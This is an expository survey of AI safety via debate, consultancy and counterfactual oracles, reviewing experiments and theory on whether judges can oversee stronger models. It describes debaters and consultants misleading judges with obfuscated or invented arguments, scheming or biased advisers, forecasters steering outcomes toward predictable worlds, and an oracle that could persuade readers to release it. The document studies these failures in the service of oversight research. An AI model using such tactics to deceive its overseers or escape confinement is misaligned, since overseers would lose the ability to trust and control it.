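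Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own answers, and they count it as an advantage that nobody has to lie. A debate is open if at least one debater chooses its side, and assigned if developers or a coin flip give each debater its side. Irving and colleagues used assigned sides only for testing. They made one debater the liar to see whether the honest one would win, and they suggested drawing sides at random when the debaters are people, who might otherwise both choose to be honest. Assigning sides also guarantees that the debaters disagree. If both give the same answer, picking a winner doesn't show whether that answer is right.

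A debate can also favor whoever speaks first or last. Irving and colleagues proposed using the same model for both debaters, which makes them equally able but doesn't remove the effect of speaking order. In their small experiment with images of handwritten digits, when the liar could change its story, the honest debater won 81.5% of the six-pixel games if it moved second and 67.4% if it moved first. They suggested having the debaters speak simultaneously, holding two debates with the order reversed, or giving one debater a handicap, as in the board game Go.

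### What an assigned debater earns

Suppose a debater gains 1 point for winning and loses 1 for losing, and the judge picks the true answer 80% of the time. A debater assigned the false answer wins 20% of its debates, so its expected score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and its opponent's is 0.6. If the debater on the false side admitted that its answer was wrong, it would certainly lose and score −1, which is 0.4 points below its expected score for defending the answer.

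If the same debater could raise its chance of winning from 20% to 35% by misleading the judge, its expected score would rise to −0.3. The debater on the true side has a similar incentive, since an invented statistic that raised its chance from 80% to 90% would add 0.2 points to its expected score. Accuracy affects each debater's reward only through the verdict.

In an open debate, the same judge does reward a debater for choosing the true answer. The table gives Alice's expected score, assuming each debater wins half the time when their answers match.

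| Alice's answer | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | +0.6 |
| False | −0.6 | 0 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns 0.6 more by giving the true answer. If the judge is right with probability q, this accuracy incentive is 2q − 1. It disappears when the judge does no better than guessing, and on questions where the judge is usually wrong, Alice earns more by giving the false answer. Assigning sides removes this incentive because Alice no longer chooses between the rows of the table.

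A debater assigned to a side can still have a reason to make accurate statements if its opponent can expose false ones. Suppose a debater on the false side has a 20% chance of winning if it argues honestly. If it lies, its chance rises to 35% when the lie goes unanswered and falls to 5% when the opponent refutes it. If the opponent refutes the lie with probability r, the liar's overall chance of winning is 0.35 − 0.30r, which is above 20% only if r is below one half. The debater's incentive to be honest therefore depends on how often its opponent can find the flaw and get the judge to see it.

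### Lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, they hope both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They think experiments must settle whether the claim holds in each setting. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks shifted 369 people's judgments toward the manipulated side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped when the critic could classify answers better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims.

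The theoretical case for the claim is that a debater can narrow a large lie down to a small one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the method also works for counting patients. Suppose Alice says that 600 of a trial's 1,024 patients improved, when the true number is 550. Bob asks for the count in each half of the list. If Alice's two counts add up to 600, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob picks it. After ten such steps, they disagree about a single patient, whose record the judge can check without counting anything.

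Irving and colleagues prove a general version. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. A debater with the false side then always loses. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to reach that standard.

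If the judge only picks a winner, a debater that is behind has a reason to gamble, as losing Go players do when they start a large fight. It may look for a subtle argument that turns out to be important, or try a misleading one. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award any score between −1 and 1, so that a debater would lose points by taking a gamble that makes the average result worse. The judge would then have to make finer distinctions.

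### When the truth takes too long to explain

A debater can win with the false side even if nobody lies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this with a simple model called a feature debate. The world consists of a list of facts, or features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters simultaneously choose answers between 0 and 1. Chance decides who speaks first, and the debaters take turns revealing one true feature at a time. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them correctly on each feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. A debater's score is how far its opponent's answer is from the judge's final estimate, minus how far its own answer is from it.

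If the question depends on no more features than each debater has turns, the correct answer wins, because an honest debater can reveal every relevant feature without help. Even one more feature than that can make the error as large as possible.

Kovařík and Carey describe three ways a debater can win with a wrong answer. One is that some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a drug counts as safe only if all ten trial sites report no serious harm, and the judge initially gives each site an even chance of a clean report. All ten reports are clean, but each debater has only five turns. The honest debater reveals five clean reports, while its opponent talks about something else. The judge now thinks the drug has a 1 in 32 chance of being safe. The opponent, which answered 0 (not safe), scores 0.94 and the honest debater scores −0.94, although every statement was true.

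Other questions are unstable. If the answer depends on whether the number of clean sites is odd or even, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until the last site is known. Two debaters assigned the answers 0 and 1 would tie, even though one of them is wrong. A judge with different starting beliefs might confidently change sides after every statement.

Finally, a debater can stall by revealing a fact that seems to refute the other side's case but has an innocent explanation. The honest debater must spend a turn explaining it, or several if the explanation is complicated, and may run out of time before making its own case.

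Kovařík and Carey also analyze debates in which each argument is independent evidence and the judge adds up the weights. The best strategy for both debaters is to present their strongest evidence first. Suppose the true side has 100 studies of weight 1 and the false side has three of weight 2. After three turns each, the false side leads by 6 to 3. The true side doesn't take the lead until the seventh turn. A short debate therefore favors a side with a few strong arguments over a side with many weaker ones.

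A large advantage for whoever speaks last is one warning sign of a bad debate. In a feature debate, if reversing the speaking order changes the scores a lot, the verdict is probably far from the truth. Randomizing the order makes the contest fair to the debaters but doesn't make the verdict more accurate. A small advantage doesn't prove that the debate works. In the example with 103 studies, speaking order makes no difference, yet a short debate still gives the wrong result.

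### Flaws that nobody can find

In the patient-counting example, Bob has to know which half of the list Alice is lying about. Sometimes neither debater can know. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this problem of obfuscated arguments with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime. Alice claims that it is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. One of those claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. He can only guess a range, so Alice will probably win.

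In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to the supporting claims made by Alice, the prover. He doesn't have to search for the flaw in her argument, and she can't exploit his uncertainty if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The cost falls on honest provers whose arguments are fragile. The guarantee requires an argument to be stable. Suppose that each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors change the conclusion is at most ρ·ε. When two-thirds of studies say that a drug works, the claim that most studies say so has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs 20 claims all to be true has ρ = 20, so a 5% doubt about each claim could be enough to overturn it. A prover with only fragile arguments loses on average even if it is right, because the protocol can't tell its arguments from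 obfuscated ones. (The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, which a version from July 2026 corrects.)

If the argument is stable and the prover can answer all of its subquestions, an honest prover receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. For any prover strategy, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover gets right, plus a small error η. A prover that always defends the false answer can therefore be limited to η. This gives the prover an incentive to choose the true answer, but the incentive may be small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest reward could be as low as 1/256, when the reward in the final round can be as high as 1. The error η must be smaller still, and the estimator needs roughly four times as much computation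 to halve it.

The estimator also has to suit the particular prover it faces, and its guarantee holds only on average across questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. In this version, Alice again breaks her claim into supporting claims and says which are true. Bob doesn't need to know which of them are false. He wins immediately if he shows that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise, he picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

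Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a drug support it, when in fact no majority does. She must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of the papers she counts as supportive, chosen at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. But if she claims that only 50 of 99 papers support the drug, a single false claim could change the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules stop her from relying on such a narrow margin.

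Li and colleagues prove that when arguments are stable, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, the best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins. A dishonest Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is only 1 in 64 for ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, lying may lower her average score by just 0.03 points per debate. Developers would need to repeat the debate about 190 times to have a 95% chance of catching her. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 checks needed to examine every claim if each splits into 99, and Li and colleagues prove that no method limited to querying the judge can do fundamentally better.

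Both protocols treat the judge's answers to the final, simplest questions as correct by definition, so their guarantees don't protect against a debater that can mislead the judge on those questions.

### Rules for choosing a winner

A debater assigned the false side may lose simply because it has less evidence to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer study how a judge could exploit this. In their model, the debaters care only about winning. The judge can check the evidence, knows roughly how much each side might have, and announces in advance how it will decide each combination of arguments.

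In the main example, a politician asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage tends to help or harm productivity. Each must submit four historical cases that support their side. One side has 32 cases and the other has eight, but the politician doesn't know which. Both can easily find four, so counting the submitted cases doesn't help the politician decide. However, the side with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 different sets of four, and the other from only 70.

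The politician can therefore mark a random 0.45% of all possible sets for each economist as special, and announce that a special set beats an ordinary one. If both economists submit special sets, the politician uses a winner drawn at random in advance for that pair of sets. The economist with more evidence has about 160 special sets on average, and the other usually has none. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind, which ignores how good the individual cases are, picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

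This result requires each economist to know what evidence the other has. If they don't, the politician can rank all the possible sets of evidence at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with less evidence would then win about 0.2% of the time. In both versions, the debaters remain completely partisan, and the verdict is accurate because the facts give the right side more options. The method fails if the false side has as much usable evidence as the true one. Finding a rule that never errs, or even determining whether one exists, is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

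### Learning which arguments win

Most of these results describe what the best strategies would achieve. Real debaters have to learn from verdicts, without seeing the true answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this process. A proposer gives an answer and defends it, and a responder argues for the opposite. Both know a set of ways the judge might decide, but not which one the judge uses.

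In one example, a proposer and a responder repeatedly debate the same yes-or-no question, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. The first makes the judge give the true answer whatever the responder says, while the second lets the responder's reply determine the verdict. The proposer picks its initial answer and argument at random and changes its approach only after losing. With probability 1/4, it starts with the false answer and the second argument. If the responder's reply supports that answer, the proposer wins, keeps making the same choices, and is wrong in every round.

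The responder can make this mistake even if it tries to minimize its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer always has an unbeatable argument, so every response is equally good by that standard. Lechner and colleagues fix this by judging the responder only on rounds it could have won. The responder then challenges every answer, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Opposition can still hinder learning. In another example, opponents that follow the improved rule can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. But this comparison assumes the cooperating debaters already have accuracy as their goal. Developers who can't check the answers have no obvious way to train that goal, and two debaters with a shared reward might instead agree to cheat.

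Wrong verdicts can make learning much harder. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some sets of possible judges, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a smaller term. So if a debate judge errs at a low but steady rate, the debaters could give false answers much more often than the judge errs.

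## What have experiments with assigned and chosen sides found?

In experiments, debate judges have picked the right answer between about 50% and 88% of the time. Most researchers assigned the sides, because they wanted to measure how much an opponent helps a judge who can't work out the answer alone. Only a few let models choose, and the results of those experiments are hard to compare with the rest.

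### People debating short stories

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and a random draw decided who defended which. Judges chose when to end the debate. Their scores came from a proper scoring rule, minus a small penalty for each extra round.

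Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single expert defended one answer that was right half the time. The debates also ended sooner, after 2.7 rounds on average compared with 4 for consultancies.

Experts arguing the false side in a consultancy fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. The most common reason judges got debates wrong, in 46% of cases, was that the honest debater had overlooked something useful in the story.

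Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough for judges to notice, but couldn't fully dispel their doubts when it was honest.

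### Language models as debaters and judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger debaters on the same kind of story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the most persuasive one went to the judge. The judges, who were people or weaker language models, again couldn't see the story. Debate raised the model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and the human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy with assigned answers.

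These judges lacked information that the debaters had. An overseer of a very capable AI system may have all the information and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for assigned answers, and four models of varying ability judged.

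Debate beat consultancy throughout. But it clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when judging its own debates. Judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

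Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their best judge got wrong. Twelve were logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge hadn't used it.

### Training models to win

The debaters in those experiments followed instructions, and nobody had trained them to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, by having it debate copies of itself about the short stories. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training favored the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. It became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, although nothing in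 the debaters' reward depended on the true answer.

Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start of training, while the trained consultant quoted fewer, and almost all the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first. The consultant's tactics also carried over poorly to a different judge, which suggests that it had learned the weaknesses of the judge it trained against.

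Arnesen and colleagues then separated the possible sources of debate's advantage by changing how much of the argument the judge saw:

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One case, for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Separate cases for each answer, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both cases side by side, written independently | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can respond to the other | 77% |

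Debate was nine points more accurate than consultancy, and seven of those points come from hearing a case for each answer. The debaters' replies to each other account for at most the other two, and debates with only one round of speeches were as accurate as longer ones.

Arnesen and colleagues trained the model on both sides of every question in equal numbers, which is a stricter balance than a coin flip would give. They measured how often the model won and how accurate the judge was, but didn't test whether balanced training left the model without a preference between answers.

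### Is assigned consultancy a fair comparison?

These consultancies are designed so that an agreeable judge does badly. If a coin chose the consultant's answer, a judge who always sides with the consultant will be right half the time, however much the consultant knows. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. They note that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

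In the experiment with human debaters, part of debate's measured advantage over consultancy came from randomly assigning consultants to defend false answers. Judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant argued for the false answer, which implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the true one. If consultants had argued for the true answer 90% of the time, the same judges would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than in the debates. Kenton and colleagues say that forcing consultants to defend false answers probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

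In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed letting the expert choose its answer. Training would reward the expert for how convincing the judge finds its case, and users would then accept the answer it picks. Roger argues that this can work even if the expert is scheming against its users, as long as true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

Suppose the judge finds the best case for the true answer 70% convincing and the best case for the false one 60% convincing. An expert that maximizes its reward will always choose to argue for the true answer. If the side is assigned by coin flip instead, a judge that accepts any case it finds more than 50% convincing will accept both cases and be right half the time.

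Roger also describes situations in which open consultancy would work better than debate. For example, the true side might be slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions might vary so much that the result of each debate is nearly random. An expert that can't predict those variations would do best to argue for the true side, because it is more convincing on average.

An expert that can choose its side also has a reason to work out the answer, so on a long calculation it may do the work first and then defend the result. An expert with an assigned answer gains little by showing honest work, because half the time that work would support the other side. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, if trained properly, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the short stories.

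Experiments with balanced sides show how much more often a true answer wins, even though nobody in them chose a side. If judges are right 84% of the time, the true side wins 68 points more often than the false one. The same calculation works for consultancy:

| Experiment | Extra wins from the true side: debate | Extra wins from the true side: consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 68 points | 48 points |
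| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 54 points | 36 points |

On these figures, even a lone consultant would usually do better by choosing to argue for the true answer. But the figures are averages, and the questions on which a false answer wins may be the ones where people most need help.

The advantage of arguing for the truth can also vanish when judges are unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models tried to persuade people of true or false claims. When people had little confidence in their initial answers, the models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. They were a minority, since participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least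 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

### What a random side keeps out

One of the researchers behind the assigned experiments replied to Roger that nobody meant a consultant with a random side to be a practical way of getting answers. The design lets debate and consultancy start from the same position. If a model is already right 90% of the time, people can score 90% by simply believing it, which makes it hard to measure what supervision adds. The researcher thought that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

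Assigning sides at random also stops the adviser's choice of side from influencing the judge. Suppose an adviser is right about 90% of drugs and always argues for what it believes. Its choice alone gives the judge odds of 9 to 1 that its side is correct. If its argument is separate evidence that favors that side by 2 to 1, the judge should be about 95% sure. If a coin had picked the side, the judge should be only 67% sure after hearing the same argument.

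Now suppose the adviser has a stake in one drug and argues that the drug will pass, although it doesn't expect that. A judge who trusts the adviser's choice of side will be 95% sure of a false answer. If the side was assigned at random, the argument still misleads the judge, but only to 67% confidence. Random assignment loses the information in an honest adviser's choice, but it prevents a dishonest adviser from exploiting the judge's trust in that choice.

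Roger's proposal needs some of the same protection, because a judge that learns during training that the expert usually chooses correctly may start to accept every answer. The expert would then receive the highest reward whatever it said, and training could no longer improve it. Roger therefore recommends training the judge on experts with randomly assigned sides, and having it score an open consultant as if its answer had been assigned at random.

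Both sides of this dispute agree that when false answers are easier to defend, an open consultant that wants to mislead people will do so every time, while one with an assigned side will do so only half the time. Roger replied that anyone who knew they were in this situation should toss a coin instead of consulting the AI system. But people may not know that they are in it. Another critic of Roger's post added that how convincing an argument is depends on what else the judge hears. A judge shown each proof separately might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and also accept one that it is irrational, but in a debate the judge would have to compare them.

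Some researchers have since switched from assigned to chosen sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study of human judges that used only open consultancy, with and without added safeguards. It also cites a 2025 critique of assigned consultancy that proposes measuring how strongly a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

### Letting models choose

Kenton and colleagues reported results for open consultancy and for open debate, in which one debater argues for its preferred answer and the other has to oppose it. But no model chose a side in these runs. The researchers asked Gemini each question directly and treated its answer as its choice. They then selected the existing consultancies in which they had happened to assign Gemini that answer, and relabeled the existing debates in the same way.

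Gemini's preferred answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. In open consultancy, judges were as easily convinced when Gemini was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at noticing when Gemini was wrong but somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right, so their overall accuracy was no higher. But if the verdicts were used as rewards, open debate would reinforce fewer of Gemini's mistakes.

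Both participants chose their sides in the May 2026 experiments reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test.

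They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which penalizes a judge who accepts every solution. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with the share of cases deserving it that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect." If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

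| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked: consultancy | The same: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
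| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate outperformed open consultancy for the first three pairs, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on forcing consultants to lie. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. For these pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often in debate, but rejected correct ones about as often. Without a critic, the proposer's explanations made the judge more likely to accept both correct and wrong solutions. On the programming problems, consultancy still did worse than debate even with a second independent consultant.

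In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it gave the judge no useful information. The judges in these pairs also checked less once the critic had given its opinion, and tended to summarize that opinion. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability alone was not enough for success. But five pairs is a small sample, and both problems occurred in the two pairs that failed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

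Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. For the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. A single independent critique would therefore do nearly the same job at lower cost. Elasky and colleagues note that later speeches could still matter in training, but they didn't test this.

A model might also come to favor the other side after choosing one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 620 difficult questions on which two strong models had independently given different answers, one of them right. It compared holding each model to its first answer with letting the models look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers.

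The weak judges were right 49.2% of the time when the models had to keep defending their answers, about the same as guessing at random between the two answers. Their accuracy was 57.0% when the models made their cases without seeing each other's, and 62.1% when the models cooperated and were free to switch answers. The judges would have scored 64.6% by always believing the better model of each pair.

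The experiment by Jiang and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of holding a debater to its side, because they also told the models to cooperate. Their method also assumes that the models are honest. The two models nearly always agreed, and the judge accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time, so a dishonest pair could have led the judge to accept any answer. With stronger judges, ordinary debate did slightly better than cooperation. Jiang and colleagues left assigned positions to future work.

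### When the pressure to persuade rises

A method that works with mildly persuasive models may fail once training makes them much better at exploiting the judge. In August 2026, researchers tested this with a new version of the image game from the original debate proposal. A small neural network judged what a picture showed from 4 of its 36 squares. In consultancy, an agent chose an answer and all four squares. In debate, the agent still chose the answer, but an opponent picked two of the four squares to undermine that answer.

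The researchers could set how hard the agents tried. At the lowest setting, the agents picked squares at random. At the highest, they computed the choice that would influence the judge most. At settings in between, they picked at random from the better options.

When the judge was trained only on random squares and then kept fixed, a consultant became less truthful as pressure increased. From the lowest to the highest pressure, the share of pictures for which the consultant named the true answer fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, depending on the image set. Under debate, the change ranged from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 1.8. At the highest pressure, debate was ahead on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

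Debate mainly prevented losses in the judge's accuracy. It never beat the random choice of squares by more than 2.9 points, and its advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge was trained on the squares that the agents chose. On pictures of handwritten digits, a trained judge that knew the agent's answer was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and at most 94.1% in debate. The judge had learned to accept the agent's answer in most cases, but to penalize detectable lies enough to keep the agent mostly truthful.

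When the judge was well trained, a lone expert that chose its own side stayed about as accurate as a debater, which supports part of Roger's case. But the researchers could train that judge only because they knew what every picture showed. People who need an AI system's help with a question usually don't have the answers to similar ones. The judge was also a small network with little ability to follow an argument, so a more capable one might gain more from debate.

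### The missing comparison

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarizes the earlier experiments as finding that judges are less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. This is true of every experiment here with assigned sides except the one with GPT-4 as the expert. But the comparison shows the effect of having an opponent and provides little evidence about the effect of assigning sides at random.

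The closest experiment to a direct test is Kenton and colleagues' comparison of assigned and open consultancy. Judges did about equally well in both when the consultant was right, but worse in open consultancy when it was wrong. The open runs were a subset of the assigned ones, however, so the consultants behaved identically. Kenton and colleagues think the questions Gemini gets wrong on its own are harder than average, which would make its errors harder to spot.

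A proper comparison would train two copies of the same model with the same judge and questions, assigning sides to one copy and letting the other choose. In the online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger asked for the half of this experiment in which the model chooses. He wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be convincing would learn to defend answers it believes are wrong because they are easier to argue for. He also suggested adding a small reward for bad answers, to test whether the pressure toward honesty would outweigh it.

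Even that comparison wouldn't test whether assigning sides at random removes a model's preference between real outcomes, which was the original reason for doing it. The debaters in these experiments could influence only the verdict, since debating a short story or a program can't change what happens in the story or whether the program works. Researchers would have to give both copies a task like the drug adviser's, in which the answer can affect the result, and see whether either copy tries to steer the result.

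## Can a forecaster be rewarded without caring what its forecast causes?

Unlike the debaters in those experiments, a forecaster can often change the event in question, and a proper scoring rule then rewards it for making the event easier to predict. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster of an event with probability p expects to score −p(1 − p):

| Real chance that the drug passes | Expected score of an honest forecast |
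|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

The adviser gains 0.16 if the chance of a pass moves from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, so it would rather see a trial that is sure to fail than one that could go either way.

Every strictly proper scoring rule creates some preference of this kind. Armstrong and O'Rourke build such rules from a strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upward everywhere. A forecast o of a quantity F then scores

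S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)·g′(o)

where g′ is the slope of g. For a yes-or-no event, g(o) = o² − o gives the Brier score. An honest forecaster who believes p expects to score g(p). A strictly convex function can't be flat, and it always peaks at one end of its range. The forecaster therefore does best when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, warn that this preference for predictable worlds could be very dangerous in a capable system. Human life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile AI.

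### Audits instead of scores

Chan asked whether the threat of an audit could keep a forecaster honest. In one of Chan's models, a forecast pulls the real probability part of the way toward itself. If the drug has a 0.7 chance and the forecast pulls it 20% of the way, a forecast of about 0.77 gets the best expected Brier score. If the forecast pulls it halfway, the best-scoring forecast is 1.0, even though the drug's chance would then be only 0.85. Chan also modeled the opposite effect, in which a forecast of a landslide keeps the winner's supporters at home and narrows the result. In that case, the forecaster usually scores better by understating its confidence.

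Suppose that auditors fine misreports and are more likely to catch large ones. The fine pulls the forecast back toward 0.7, but never all the way. The risk of a fine grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain grows in direct proportion, so the gain from a small enough exaggeration exceeds the expected fine. Chan proves that in both models, under a strictly proper rule, no fine is large enough to make an honest forecast the best choice for any real chance between 0 and 1 except 0.5.

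Chan's remedy is to drop the score and pay a flat fee. The forecaster can then lose money only by failing an audit, so it reports 0.7. This removes its stake in the trial, but the auditor now has to supply the whole accuracy incentive by telling a forecast of 0.9 from the true 0.7. An auditor that good may not need the forecaster. Chan also says that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. (Forecasts about several options raise a further problem, for which researchers have proposed zero-sum scoring between forecasters.)

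### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle keeps the proper score but earns it only after an erasure, when an automatic scorer is the only reader of the forecast. The reward is

R = I·S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. If erasures happen with probability ε, the expected reward for answering o is

E[R | o] = ε·E[S(F, o) | erasure]

Nobody reads the oracle's forecast o during an erasure, so o can't affect F, the quantity being forecast. Proper scoring rules require this condition. The best answer is therefore E[F | erasure], the value the oracle expects F to have if nobody reads its forecast.

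Take the earlier example, in which publishing a forecast of 0.9 raises the drug's chance from 0.7 to 0.9. With erasures in 1% of episodes, the expected rewards are:

| Forecast | Ordinary Brier score | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.0021 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.0025 |

The ordinary score favors the forecast that changes the trial, and the counterfactual oracle's reward favors the honest one.

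Here chance determines whether people read the adviser's forecast or it is erased, whereas in a randomized reward chance makes gains on heads cancel losses on tails. When people read the forecast, it can influence the trial, but the adviser's reward is zero whatever happens. The reward depends on the trial's outcome only when the forecast is erased and can't affect that outcome.

The adviser must also be unable to influence whether its forecast is erased. Brier scores are never positive, so an erased forecast usually gets a negative score while a read one gets zero, and the adviser would prefer that people read it. Adding a constant to every score could reverse this preference but couldn't remove it for all questions, because the expected score depends on how uncertain each event is.

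Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind an oracle much more capable than a drug adviser. They assume that it could give at least one answer that would lead readers to release it from confinement, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. Under their design, the episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing from giving such an answer.

The automatic scorer limits what people can ask. For example, an oracle will give a useful answer about whether a treatment works only if people test the treatment after an erasure. But one erasure can cover many questions, with the scores added together. Developers can also ask for the most likely of several results, along with its probability. If g is increasing as well as convex, the expected score rises with the probability of the named result, so the oracle names the most likely one. The oracle's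 preference for predictable events is useful here because it can act on that preference only by choosing what to forecast.

### The right answer about another world

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors and customers read it, a company's profit became 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been, plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased before anyone read it.

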